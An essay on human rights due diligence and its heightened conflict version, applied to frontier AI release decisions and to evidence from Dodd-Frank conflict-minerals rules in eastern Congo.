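# Heightened human rights due diligence as a model for frontier AI deployment decisions

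## What is human rights due diligence, and what does an AI developer decide at release?

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process a company uses to find, prevent, track and report harm to people in which it is involved. The companies that usually do this are mining companies, clothing brands, oil producers and phone networks. A more demanding version, heightened due diligence, applies in and near armed conflict and adds an analysis of the conflict to the analysis of rights. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, decide who may use a model, where, and in what form. The users may include people on every side of a conflict.

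### The UN Guiding Principles

The standard text is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which contains thirty-one principles, each with a commentary. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist serving as special representative of the UN Secretary-General, spent six years on the research and consultations behind them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They create no new international law. They cover all companies, regardless of size or sector, so they already apply to AI developers.

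The first of the principles' three pillars is the state's duty to protect people from abuse by others, including companies. States must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress such abuse. A state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, but it breaches its obligations when it fails to take those steps. International human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate what their companies do abroad nor forbids them from doing so. Under Principle 7, states should also help companies in conflict-affected areas early and scrutinize them more closely.

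The second pillar is the company's responsibility to avoid infringing human rights and to deal with any harm it is involved in. This responsibility goes beyond obeying local law, and it applies even where the local government cannot or will not protect people. The relevant standards are the Universal Declaration of 1948, the two human rights covenants of 1966 and the core labour standards of the International Labour Organization. In armed conflict, companies should also respect international humanitarian law, the law of war. A "responsibility" is weaker than a "duty", and legal liability still depends mostly on national law. A company that ignores the second pillar may lose investors, permits or staff even if it is never taken to court.

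Access to remedy is the third pillar. People harmed by a company should be able to seek remedy through a court, the company's own complaints channel, or a state office such as a National Contact Point. National Contact Points hear complaints that a company breached the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Remedy can include money, an apology, restitution, punishment or a guarantee that the harm will not recur.

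Under the second pillar, a company cannot offset harm with good works, although people often argue for new technology in those terms. The United Nations' interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), says that human rights have no equivalent of carbon credits. On this view, tutoring a million schoolchildren would not make up for a model's helping a militia draw up a list of targets. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), a guide from the non-profit consultancy BSR for people who work on generative AI, concludes that a developer may not simply declare some level of human rights risk tolerable and leave it unaddressed. When two rights conflict, however, the developer has to find the least intrusive way to serve both. BSR gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to explain why a racial slur is offensive because the question contains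 the slur, so that a safeguard against discrimination restricts someone's access to information.

### The six steps

In business, "due diligence" traditionally meant the checks a buyer makes before an acquisition to protect itself. Human rights due diligence examines risks to people outside the company, and it continues for as long as the business does. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* (2018) sets out the process in six steps.

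1. **Embed.** The company adopts a policy, makes the board and particular managers responsible for it, and writes its expectations into contracts. Staff incentives should fit the policy too; a sales team on commission will otherwise work against it.
2. **Identify and assess.** It scans the whole business for risky products, sectors and countries, then looks harder at the worst of them. This means asking the people who might suffer. Where nobody can safely do that, the company turns to credible substitutes, such as local human rights defenders or independent experts.
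3. **Cease, prevent or mitigate.** It stops what is doing harm, and plans against harm that has not happened yet.
4. **Track.** It finds out whether the measures worked, from indicators such as how often the same problem comes back, and from the people on the receiving end.
5. **Communicate.** It publishes enough for outsiders to judge its response. Companies with severe risks should report formally. They may hold back what would endanger people or expose legitimate commercial secrets.
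6. **Remedy.** It repairs, or helps to repair, harm that it caused or contributed to.

The steps overlap, and the results of each inform the others. The Guiding Principles count only steps two to five as due diligence and treat the policy before them and the remedy after them as separate, but the content is much the same. A company should repeat the assessment before it enters a market, launches a product or changes a policy, and whenever conditions shift, such as when social tensions rise. An AI developer should therefore carry out an assessment before releasing a model.

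The company does nearly all of this itself. It sets the scope, rates the harms and decides how far it is to blame. The United Nations commends independent verification of the company's reports but does not require it. If the people harmed dispute the company's account of its own involvement, the OECD sensibly recommends that the company cooperate in good faith with a legitimate complaints body, but this depends largely on the company's willingness to do so.

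### Severity

No large company can deal with every risk at once, so it must prioritize them, mainly by severity. Severity has three components. Scale is how grave the harm is. Scope is how many people it affects. Irremediable character is how hard it is to restore victims to their situation before the harm, and compensation counts as a remedy only to the extent that it does this. A harm can be severe on one component alone, as the torture of a single prisoner is because of its scale.

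Human rights due diligence puts severity ahead of likelihood, whereas ordinary risk management multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. The OECD gives the example of a power station that should prepare for a natural disaster because people could die, even though the disaster may never happen. Severity also matters more than the size of the company. The United Nations guide describes a minerals trader with fewer than ten employees that buys from an area where mining is linked to armed abuse, and says its precautions must match that risk rather than its headcount. A company's salient risks are those that rank near the top when judged by severity and likelihood for the people affected.

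The method has no common scale for comparing harms. The OECD declines to rank harms against one another and concedes that priorities may depend on judgement. Each company assesses a harm's severity relative to the other harms it has found. Two AI developers could therefore assess the same model, prioritise different dangers, and both follow the guidance. The rule that severity comes first also doesn't settle how much a developer should spend on guarding against a very unlikely catastrophe.

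### Cause, contribute, directly linked

What a company must do about a harm depends on its part in it.

A company *causes* a harm when its own conduct is enough to bring it about, as when a restaurant routinely turns customers away because of their race. The company must stop the conduct and remedy the harm already done.

A company *contributes* to a harm when it acts together with others to cause it, or when it helps or encourages someone else to cause it. An internet company that gives users' data to a government, which then traces and prosecutes dissidents, may be contributing to their persecution. The company should end its own part in the harm, press the government to stop the rest, and help remedy the harm done.

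A company is *directly linked* to a harm when another party causes it and a business relationship connects the harm to the company's products, services or operations. If hospitals use a manufacturer's scanners to identify female foetuses so that parents can abort them, the manufacturer is directly linked to that practice. It does not have to provide a remedy, but it must use whatever influence it has on the hospitals. A firm whose products contain cobalt dug by children can be linked to the mine even if it has no direct contract with the mine and buys through several intermediaries.

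That influence is called leverage, which means the ability to change the conduct of whoever is causing the harm. It can come from contract terms, the prospect of future orders, joint pressure with other companies, or the threat to leave. The OECD thinks leaving must often be a real possibility for leverage to work. A company with too little leverage should try to get more. If it cannot, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. A company that stays because it has no reasonable alternative to a supplier or customer should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and should accept the legal and reputational consequences of staying. The worse the abuse, the sooner it needs to see improvement.

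These positions can shift. In an OECD example, an investor with a seat on the board of a steel plant votes against expensive equipment to treat the plant's run-off, and the run-off fouls a community's drinking water. If the investor had looked into the danger and backed another treatment plan, its position would have moved away from contribution. Such cases depend on how far the company encouraged the harm, how far it could or should have foreseen it, and whether anything it did actually reduced the risk.

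A company that is only linked to a harm can become a contributor to it by doing nothing. BSR reports the view of the B-Tech Project, a UN human rights programme on technology companies, that a company may be contributing to a harm if it knew or should have known about it and took no action. The words "should have known" matter because without them a company would be safest if it never looked for harms. BSR's example of a mere link is a chatbot with robust safeguards that bad actors break to run a disinformation campaign. If the developer learned of the break and left it open for months, the case for calling it a contributor would be much stronger, even though the product and the people running the campaign were the same.

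The line between contributing to a harm and being only linked to it is not well settled. The OECD says a contribution must be substantial, and that creating the general conditions in which harm is possible does not necessarily count. The B-Tech factors for contribution, as BSR relays them, include adding to the conditions that enable a third party to do harm with a product. Read literally, that factor would cover almost any general-purpose model, while far fewer releases would clearly meet the OECD's test. BSR calls the distinction blurred and its own flowchart illustrative. The distinction matters to an AI developer because a contributor owes the victims a remedy and a company with only a link does not.

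### The choices in a release

"Release" sounds like a single act, and companies announce it as one. It is really a bundle of decisions. In its separate guidance for AI, the OECD treats deployment as making a system available for use through any channel, the distribution of open-source software included. (The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" for the organisation that uses the system, which causes some confusion.)

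The developer first decides how people will access the model, because this limits its other release decisions. With hosted access, the model stays on servers run by the developer or its cloud partner, and users send requests to it over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, limit what an account may do, and close the account. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Users then run the model on their own machines and can alter it, including by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer will seldom see a breach and cannot switch off the copy. Other arrangements fall in between. For example, a model may be installed on a customer's isolated network, where the developer has a contract but may see little of how the model is used.

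The developer of a hosted model next decides which countries to accept accounts and payments from, and which languages to test the model in properly. Blocking a country is only partly effective, because people disguise their location or buy access through resellers. A block also applies to everyone in the country, so one meant to keep out an armed group also keeps out hospitals.

A developer also chooses its customers. It can sell to the public through an app, to businesses that build the model into their own products, or to governments, including their police and armed forces. The same model raises different questions with each, and risk depends on the combination of user and place as much as on either one. Many users buy from another company rather than from the developer. For example, a company that builds a translation service on a hosted model may sell it to a ministry the developer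 has never dealt with. The developer still has some leverage through its terms of use and its ability to cut off the service.

A developer can also adjust a model's capabilities by releasing several versions, with or without the power to search the web, run code, analyse images or act on a user's behalf over many steps. The developer decides which requests the model refuses, which filters to add, and whether vetted users, such as security researchers, get a version with fewer limits. Each restriction has its own drawbacks, as the question about the racial slur showed.

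The developer also decides how quickly to widen access to a model. It can release the model to everyone at once, or start with its own staff and expand to selected testers, a few customers, and finally the public. A staged release is useful only if the developer learns something at each stage and is willing to stop. Staging works poorly with open weights because no further stage is possible after the first public download, though the developer can run a hosted trial before releasing the weights.

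After releasing a hosted model, a developer can suspend an account within minutes, and can also remove a feature, stop serving a country or withdraw the whole model. It cannot recall what the model has already produced, such as a forged video in circulation or working malicious code, and withdrawal may itself hurt people who have come to rely on the service. A developer cannot withdraw published weights, so the decision to publish permanently settles which countries and customers get the model, and with which capabilities. In due diligence terms, the developer gives up nearly all its leverage before it knows what it will need that leverage for.

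Human rights due diligence was made for businesses such as mines and phone networks, which operate in particular places. A mine's owner can find and consult its neighbours, and a phone network has a licence from a particular government and masts in particular towns. A frontier model may reach most countries in its first week, and its developer will never meet most of the people it affects. Can the same process structure the choices a developer makes at release, and can anyone make the developer follow it?

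## What more must a company do in or near a conflict?

Heightened due diligence requires a company to learn who is fighting and why, work out how its presence changes the fighting, and deal with those effects even when its own conduct infringes nobody's rights.

### Where the heightened version comes from

The Guiding Principles contain no separate process for conflict. Principle 7 sets out what states should do about companies in conflict-affected areas. Because gross abuses are more likely in a conflict, a state should help companies early and deny public support to any company that is involved in gross abuses and refuses to help deal with them. It should also make sure that its laws and their enforcement are effective against such abuses. If the government of the country in conflict cannot do this, the company's home state should. The Principles give companies themselves only brief advice,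 elsewhere in the text. *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (Miller, Cechvala and Kaye, 2025) summarizes that advice as treating the risk of complicity in other people's abuses as a matter of legal compliance and trying not to make the conflict worse.

The Human Rights Council appoints a panel of independent experts, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, to promote the Principles. In *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (2020), the Working Group acknowledged that the Principles mention no different type of due diligence for conflict. It derived one from proportionality, the idea that a higher risk calls for a more thorough process. Conflict raises the risk of gross abuse, so due diligence should be more thorough there.

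That argument justifies a more careful version of the ordinary process, but it doesn't show why a company should also examine effects that are not human rights abuses. Miller and colleagues argue that it should because ordinary due diligence overlooks company actions that start or prolong violence, and violence makes grave abuses much more likely. A company that helps restart a war has therefore put people's rights at risk, even if it treated everyone it dealt with properly. This is reasonable, but it requires the company to foresee a longer and less certain chain of events than the one between a steel plant and a polluted river.

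In 2022, the Working Group and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published a guide for companies, *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence for Business in Conflict-Affected Contexts*. Miller and colleagues wrote the accompanying training guide, which UNDP issued in November 2025 and corrected in April 2026. None of this guidance is binding, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Geopolitics and conflict*.

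Miller and colleagues divide the work into eight steps, most of which match the OECD's six. The main additions are an initial study of the conflict and a check, before the company acts, that its remedy for one harm will not cause another. For example, a company that builds a clinic for a village it has harmed may anger the village next door. Publishing the results is also riskier, because the parties to the conflict can read them and some may take a detailed disclosure as a provocation.

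### What triggers it

The Working Group sets out four groups of triggers, drawing on a 2014 UN framework for preventing genocide and other atrocity crimes.

- Armed conflict and other instability. Besides war itself, this covers abrupt changes of regime, disputes over power, growing armed or radical opposition, war in a neighbouring country, humanitarian crises, and economic strain such as mass unemployment or deep inequality between groups.
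- Weak or absent state structures. The signs are courts that lack independence, security forces that civilians do not control, and high levels of corruption.
- A record of serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, especially where the state never punished those responsible, compensated the victims or reformed the army and courts.
- Warning signals. These include stockpiles of weapons, militia activity, emergency laws, the suspension of state institutions, hate speech against particular groups, bans on communication channels, and the expulsion of journalists or non-governmental organizations.

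Mass violence takes preparation, so the warning signals give a company time to act. Miller and colleagues say companies cope better with violence if they built relationships with local people beforehand, since doing so afterwards is extremely difficult. The triggers still apply after the fighting ends. The Working Group treats reconstruction as part of the conflict because governments then face pressure to attract investment on any terms while their institutions are still fragile.

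The expectation of heightened due diligence applies even to companies with no staff or buildings in the area, if they buy from it or supply products and services to it. The Working Group rejects any exception for technology companies. It sees no fundamental difference in outcome between a mining operation whose trucks a known militia uses to attack a community and a social platform that lets known extremists post calls for such an attack.

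In practice the company decides whether a trigger is present. None of the UN texts gives a court, a UN body or a government office the job of declaring an area conflict-affected, and the term has no agreed definition. Miller and colleagues offer a checklist of eighteen questions. A yes to any of them suggests that heightened due diligence is warranted, unless the company's business is very limited in scope and scale. One question asks whether there is evidence of past or ongoing violations of human rights or humanitarian law, and another asks whether hate speech against particular groups is increasing. It would be hard to answer no to both for most countries, including peaceful democracies. The training guide's rule of thumb for uncertain cases is "If in doubt, carry it out." A large company that followed the checklist and this rule literally would apply the heightened process almost everywhere,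 which would leave less attention for wars.

A company that wants to avoid heightened due diligence can choose whichever public list or definition suits it. The Geneva Academy, a research institute, classifies armed conflicts, the OECD and the World Bank list fragile states, and the European Union has a list for mineral buyers. The World Bank's list does not include every affected country, and the EU's is only illustrative. The company could also use the definition in the EU's regulation on conflict minerals. For places with no current or recent fighting, that definition seems to require both weak governance and widespread, systematic violations, whereas the Working Group would treat either as a reason to look more closely.

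### Analysing the conflict

The Working Group's conflict analysis has three steps. The company identifies the root causes of tension and the events that could set off violence. It maps the main actors, including their motives and their capacity and opportunity to commit violence. Then it works out how its own operations, products or services affect relations between those actors.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a real oil project, whose location they disguise as "Swati County" in a country called Yamazia. Two mostly herding groups, the Swati and the Achur, have long raided each other's livestock and competed for water and pasture. Guns have come in from civil wars across the borders, and the state barely polices the area. Local media call the clashes traditional, which gives the government an excuse to do nothing, but the clashes also involve current interests. When a hydroelectric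 dam was announced twenty-five years ago, Achur groups drove out the Swati who lived near the site in order to control the jobs, the contracts and the water. Three government commissions have since drawn the county boundary in three different places, and nobody has enforced any of them.

The actors include politicians who stir up hatred at election time and criminals who steal livestock for profit. The Working Group uses the term "mobilizers" for people who can rally others to violence or to peace. A good analysis also covers anything that is holding violence back, such as a local peace committee. The company should take particular care with human rights defenders, who may share a rebel group's complaints but pursue them peacefully. If it mistakes them for rebels and reports them to the authorities, it could put them in serious danger.

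The company has found oil on the Swati side, close to the disputed boundary, and plans to pump in water from the dam's reservoir on the Achur side. An ordinary human rights assessment would probably cover land compensation, pollution and working conditions. It could easily miss the risk that announcing a new well will set off another round of expulsions, as the dam did.

This is why the Working Group insists that businesses "are not neutral actors", even if they take no side. Its examples involve companies that behave well. One company hires guards because the area is dangerous. The guards behave impeccably, but their presence changes the local balance and may lead to escalation. Another company's hiring fully complies with human rights standards, but people come to believe that one group is getting the jobs, and resentment grows. A third buys land in a simple transaction, but the land was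 available only because somebody had forced the previous occupants off it.

The Working Group does not estimate how often such things happen, and "not neutral" covers everything from a trivial effect to a decisive one. The claim is most useful as a reminder that a company shouldn't assume it has no effect on a conflict just because it has no opinion about it. A company can still be impartial by staying visibly independent of both the government's war effort and the rebels', and by saying nothing that supports either side or excuses its abuses.

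A company has to get most of its information from local people. Their perceptions matter as well as the facts, because a false belief that the mine favours one tribe can start a fight as easily as a true one. But people with a stake in the outcome may deliberately mislead the company, and armed groups may punish people for talking to it. Miller and colleagues therefore advise companies to check each account against the others. They admit that companies sometimes have only "less bad" options.

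The Working Group's best evidence that this effort is worthwhile comes from Colombia's civil war. An engineering company and an energy company each completed a major project in insurgent-controlled territory. Both spent two years on community development before starting technical work, and local people then helped them deal with problems, including the armed groups. These are both successes, though, and the Working Group does not say how many companies made a similar effort and failed.

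### Which harms come first

The ordinary rule is that the most severe harms come first. For conflicts, the Working Group also asks how likely an issue is to create or worsen conflict, and how severe the consequences for human rights would be. For example, an employee's religion may be a minor matter in most places but a major one where religious groups are fighting each other. The Working Group puts issues that are serious for both human rights and the conflict first, then those serious only for the conflict, and finally those serious only for human rights, on the grounds that conflict usually does more severe harm to more people.

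Suppose a copper company opens a mine in a valley where farmers and herders fought a few years ago. Police clear forty herder families from the site by force. The company hires by written test, and most jobs go to farmers, who had better schools. A contractor's drillers, who come from both communities, work without masks and breathe in silica dust, which causes an incurable lung disease. In the 2020 order, the evictions come first, the hiring second and the dust third.

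UNDP's correction of April 2026 dealt with exactly this. Miller and colleagues now describe the three categories as "not a fixed mitigation queue". Severity decides the order, and an issue's potential to drive conflict counts towards its severity. At the mine, the evictions still come first. If the valley is calm, the dust now comes before the hiring, because the lung damage is permanent and the company could change its hiring within months. If former fighters are already using the list of new employees to recruit angry herders, the hiring comes before the dust. (In practice masks are cheap, and a sensible manager would not make the drillers wait for anything.)

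The correction is an improvement, because the old order was a shortcut based on the usual effects of conflict and could have ranked a fatal disease below a quarrel that was easy to settle. But the new rule depends on a forecast, so two managers who disagree about how calm the valley is will rank the same problems differently. The forecast also reintroduces likelihood, which normally counts for less than severity.

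### Armed groups and complaints

Companies can find plenty of guidance on working with soldiers and private guards, but very little on rebels and militias. The Working Group consulted companies and humanitarian organizations and found that even aid agencies had rarely discussed the subject openly. Its advice is therefore based on personal experience and anecdote.

It tells companies to learn what an armed group wants, what territory it holds and how much local support it has. Some groups let businesses operate because they hope to gain international legitimacy. Others want money or supplies, or attack a company because it represents foreign interests. Head office should have a strategy for dealing with armed groups, since companies mostly leave these contacts to field staff or even local villagers. The Working Group would also like companies to share information with one another, but most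 companies think their lawyers would object.

The guidance is inconsistent about contact with armed groups when the law forbids it. Miller and colleagues say that a company should engage with armed groups only if doing so is safe and legal. The Working Group accepts that a company may have no choice, and says the company then has an interest in keeping governments informed, even when the contact is officially forbidden. A manager whose only supply road passes a banned group's checkpoint would find different advice in the two texts. Companies can face criminal charges for dealing with such groups. The cement company Lafarge, for example, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to conspiring to support terrorist organizations in Syria.

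The company's complaints channel also matters more in a conflict. If the courts have collapsed or the government is suppressing civil society, it may be the only place people can take a complaint. They will also be more afraid to use it, so the company must keep complaints confidential and protect those who make them. The company should not try to settle allegations of killing or torture itself. The Working Group recommends the approach of Guías Colombia, an initiative on business and human rights. When a complaint concerns abuse by the army or an armed group, the company informs the competent authorities and tells the victims how to reach the International Committee of the Red Cross. But if the army is accused, informing the authorities may expose the person who complained, and the Working Group gives no rule for choosing between reporting and confidentiality.

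The damage can also be harder to repair. A company can compensate a family for its land, but if it has set two communities against each other, money may not reconcile them. Miller and colleagues suggest mediation or dialogue between the groups.

### Staying and leaving

The Guiding Principles do not deal directly with leaving a conflict zone, so the Working Group derives a standard of responsible exit from the general rule that a company must consider the risks of any course of action to the people it affects. The company should plan its departure in advance, and Miller and colleagues say it should ideally do so when it plans its arrival. It should give workers, suppliers and communities reasonable notice, keep paying staff during a temporary suspension, and protect employees who cannot get out. If it runs a clinic or a school, it should hand over the service to someone who can continue it.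 If it sells the business, it should assess the buyer's capacity to respect human rights and ask for specific policies. Miller and colleagues ask trainees to judge whether Telenor, a Norwegian phone company, met this standard when it left Myanmar.

The decision to leave depends on whether leaving would worsen tensions or violence and whether the harm to people would outweigh the benefits. Neither the Working Group nor Miller and colleagues specify a point at which a company must leave. A company that would rather stay can nearly always claim, often correctly, that some employees or customers would suffer if it left.

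*Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023), a note from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), clarifies what the Guiding Principles expect of companies deciding whether to stay or leave. B4Ukraine, a campaign for companies to leave Russia, cites the note in *The Business of Leaving* for the point that paying taxes to a government does not by itself make a company "involved with" that government's abuses. The case for leaving therefore has to rest on something more, such as what the company sells and to whom.

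Some companies cannot leave, or say they cannot, and the Working Group calls them captive. Most are local businesses whose owners and workers live in the war zone with their families, so withdrawal may turn them into refugees. In Syria, businesses that tried to stay open faced physical and economic pressure from the warring parties, as well as international sanctions. Other companies depend on a resource that is hard to find elsewhere, such as coltan, an ore used in electronics. The Working Group says the Democratic Republic of the Congo has 70 per cent of known coltan reserves. These two cases deserve different treatment, because a shopkeeper in Aleppo has far fewer options than a multinational electronics company. The Working Group does not settle when a captive business could plead necessity as a defence, and asks for more clarity on the question.

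### When humanitarian law applies

Unlike the guidance on due diligence, international humanitarian law is binding. It applies only in armed conflict, which includes military occupation. Riots and protests do not trigger it, although they may well trigger heightened due diligence. The law protects a company's staff and property. According to the Working Group, it also binds businesses, and individual managers and staff, whose activities are "closely linked" to the conflict.

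An activity may be closely linked to a conflict if it gives direct military, logistical or financial support to one of the parties. It can count even if it takes place far from the fighting or the company did not intend to help that side. A trucking company that delivers fuel to an army's depots would probably meet the test, even if it regards the army as just another customer, but a bakery that sells bread to the general public, including soldiers, probably would not. The Working Group concedes that cases in between can be difficult, because so many business activities have some connection to a war.

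"Closely linked" is easy to confuse with "directly linked", the weakest degree of involvement under the Guiding Principles, where a company need only use its leverage. A company whose activity is closely linked to a war has legal obligations, and its staff risk prosecution if they breach them. Miller and colleagues blur the two when they suggest that a company might be linked to hostilities because a party to the conflict is part of its value chain. That could cover an electronics company that buys metal, through several traders, from a mine run by a militia. The Working Group's wording, which refers to direct support, is narrower.

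The Working Group tells companies to watch for forced displacement, forced labour, abusive security forces, the purchase of pillaged goods, and the use of their property by others for gross abuses. Miller and colleagues add the supply of prohibited weapons and any part in moving an occupying power's population into occupied territory. Many states have written international crimes into their own criminal law, so national courts can try such cases. In those cases, at least, a prosecutor and a judge decide whether the company has broken the law. But in 2020 the Working Group noted that few businesses or managers had been investigated or prosecuted, despite numerous allegations.

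## Did due diligence on conflict minerals reduce violence?

Due diligence on conflict minerals probably did not reduce violence. A US law passed in 2010 requires companies to investigate whether the metals they use helped fund war in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). This is the longest-running legal duty of its kind, so economists have had time to measure the results. Most found that violence did not fall, and several found that it rose around gold mines. They disagree about how much of the rise the law caused.

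### What the laws require

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the DRC and its neighbours. Manufacturers use tin in solder, tungsten in drill bits, and tantalum, which comes from coltan, in the capacitors of phones and computers. Armed groups were making money from the mines, mostly by taxing miners, and Congress expected that reducing this income would put pressure on them to stop fighting. Parker and Vadheim (2014), in an early draft of *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, quote Barney Frank, one of the law's sponsors, as wanting to "cut off funding to people who kill people".

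The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies listed in the United States, wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the process. A company first checks whether any of the four metals is necessary to a product it makes or has made for it. If so, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by asking its suppliers. If it has reason to believe the metal may have come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, and may not be scrap, it must trace the source, find out whether armed groups benefited, and publish a report.

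The law does not penalize a company that discovers it has been funding a militia. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that the company only has to report the fact. Congress was relying on the embarrassment of disclosure to discourage such funding.

Nearly all the companies that investigate follow the OECD's guidance for minerals from conflict-affected and high-risk areas. Its five steps are largely the same as the OECD's general due diligence process. The main addition is the fourth step, in which independent auditors check the smelters and refiners.

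The European Union's Regulation 2017/821, which took effect in January 2021, applies the OECD's standards to importers of the same four metals. It is broader than the US law because it also covers importers that aren't listed on a stock exchange and isn't limited to minerals from the DRC and its neighbours (Chang and Christensen, *Can Audits Shift the Battleground?*, 2024).

### Why auditors go to the smelters

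A manufacturer may have about a thousand suppliers over many tiers, and electronic parts can pass back and forth between the same factories several times. At the other end, the DRC has an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 mines for these metals, many of them remote and most dug by hand. Auditors cannot cover either end properly. A limited number of smelters and refiners, which GAO calls a "choke point", process ore from many mines into metal for many factories. The smelter is also the last good place to check where ore came from, because smelting removes the waste rock that could help to show where tin, tantalum or tungsten ore was dug.

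The best-known audit programme, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, sends independent assessors to examine how smelters buy their ore and lists the smelters that pass. An estimated 79 per cent of the companies that filed reports in 2023 used data from such a programme.

Smelters treat their sources as trade secrets, however. Some programmes therefore give customers only a risk category, or a combined list of the countries their smelters buy from. A phone maker can learn that a smelter passed without learning where its tin came from. Some smelters have also left the programmes, arguing that the US rule doesn't apply to many of the companies that buy from them.

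The auditors also depend on records made at the mine, where agents typically seal the ore in a bag and attach a numbered tag or similar label. Even a perfect audit of the smelter's paperwork could miss ore with a false tag. In April 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that ore from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, had passed through the most widely used tagging scheme with tags from approved mines.

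*Supply Chain Governance at a Distance* argues that governments have in effect outsourced supply chain regulation to industry associations, which govern through audits and checklists, and that this conflicts with the aims of human rights due diligence. The objection is persuasive for conflict minerals, because an audit of a smelter on another continent barely involves the people who live beside the mines.

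### What the companies found out

In 2023, 1,017 companies filed reports with the SEC. GAO examined a random sample of 100 and estimated that 62 per cent of the companies that carried out due diligence could not tell whether their metals came from the DRC or its neighbours, up from 53 per cent in 2022 and 44 per cent in 2020. The 2023 estimate could be out by as much as ten percentage points, so the apparent increase may be exaggerated, but there is no sign that companies improved with practice.

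Only 15 per cent of the companies that carried out due diligence in 2023 could say whether their metals had benefited armed groups, and all of those said they had not. Between 2021 and 2023 the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited 829 mines in eastern DRC and found armed groups at 29 per cent of them. Armed groups, army units or criminal networks were interfering at 55 per cent of the gold mines and 35 per cent of the others. The companies may have been telling the truth, since careful buyers can avoid such mines and gold in particular can be sold in other markets. But because no company in the sample reported that its metals had benefited armed groups, the reports give little help in identifying the mines that do.

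Few of these reports are independently audited. The original rule would have made companies state publicly if they had not found a product to be "DRC conflict free", but in 2014 an appeals court held that this violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then announced that a company needed an independent audit of its report only if it chose to call its products conflict free. No company in GAO's sample made that claim, and only seven of the 1,017 companies filed an audit. The guidance thus gives companies a reason to be vague, because they can avoid an audit by not calling their products conflict free.

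In April 2017 SEC staff went further and said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the due diligence part of the report. The commissioners could still take action, but some companies concluded that the SEC would not penalise them. Filings fell every year from 2014 to 2022, from 1,321 to 1,005, although mergers and companies leaving the stock market may account for some of the drop.

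Congress had also told the Department of Commerce to assess how accurate the audits were. In 2016 GAO reported that the department had not done so. GAO asked the department for a plan but had not received one by April 2024.

### When the buyers left

The law allowed companies to buy minerals from the DRC, but the cheapest way to comply was to buy them elsewhere. Most manufacturers could do without Congolese supplies, because the country produced only a tiny fraction of the world's gold, tin and tungsten, and about 15 per cent of its coltan (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018, *More legislation, more violence?*).

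In September 2010, two months after the law passed, President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining, the small-scale kind done with hand tools, in three eastern provinces. He lifted the ban in March 2011. Within weeks, a coalition of electronics companies that included Apple, Dell, HP and Microsoft stopped buying from smelters unless they could prove their ore had not funded the conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 per cent of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying from the country. Chinese traders kept buying, but Parker and Vadheim cite discounts of up to 80 per cent on the world price.

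The five eastern provinces had between 710,000 and 860,000 artisanal miners in 2007. A study by the economist Jeffrey Bloem, which GAO cites, found that the law reduced the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines by 42 to 51 per cent. Good Authority's *In eastern Congo economic colonialism in the guise of ethical consumption* describes a large part of the local mining economy as forced into "illegality or collapse" when some buyers went "Congo-free". Before the law, armed men, including government soldiers, had controlled or regularly visited about half of the mines, so buyers who left the region also stopped buying from the mines where armed men had no regular presence.

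Leaving this way fell short of the standard for responsible exit, but section 1502 covered only the harm linked to a company's purchases. A company could therefore produce a cleaner report by cutting off miners who had never dealt with a militia. An AI developer that blocks a whole country likewise improves its own record by cutting off people who have done no harm.

### Did violence rise?

Parker and Vadheim use an idea from the economist Mancur Olson to explain why the policy might backfire. An armed group that controls a mine and expects to stay, which Olson called a stationary bandit, has a reason to tax the miners rather than rob them, and to keep rival groups away. If the price of tin collapses, the tax is worth much less, and the group may loot the village, or leave and fight someone else for a gold mine. Gold kept its value because it is easy to hide and smuggle, and most Congolese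 gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the US rule doesn't reach.

The published version of *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) found that looting of civilians increased and battles shifted towards gold-mining territories. Its method, which became the standard one, was to compare how violence changed after July 2010 in the territories that the policies targeted with how it changed elsewhere in eastern DRC. If violence would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the policies.

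Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines instead of 659, and with data up to the end of 2015 instead of 2012. The policies targeted 27 of the 70 territories they studied. In a targeted territory with the average number of gold mines, about 47, battles became 44 per cent more frequent, looting 51 per cent and violence against civilians 28 per cent. These increases were from fairly low levels. The chance of a battle in a given month had been 12.7 per cent in the targeted territories, and the increase linked to gold added a little under six percentage points. In territories without gold mines, none of the three rose significantly.

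GAO extended the data to the end of 2022 and found no evidence that violence had fallen. In the average targeted territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in any month was 43 to 95 per cent higher than before the law, depending on how GAO set up the calculation. Members of the same team later published *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026), where the main estimates are increases of 69 per cent for violent events and 102 per cent for battles. The two publications count as one piece of evidence because their researchers and data are largely the same.

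The team tested whether increased reporting could explain the result for gold. A new monitoring group, the Kivu Security Tracker, began reporting in 2017 and could have made violence seem to increase by recording more of it. The result for gold held when the team removed the events that only this group had reported, and also when they ended the data in 2016.

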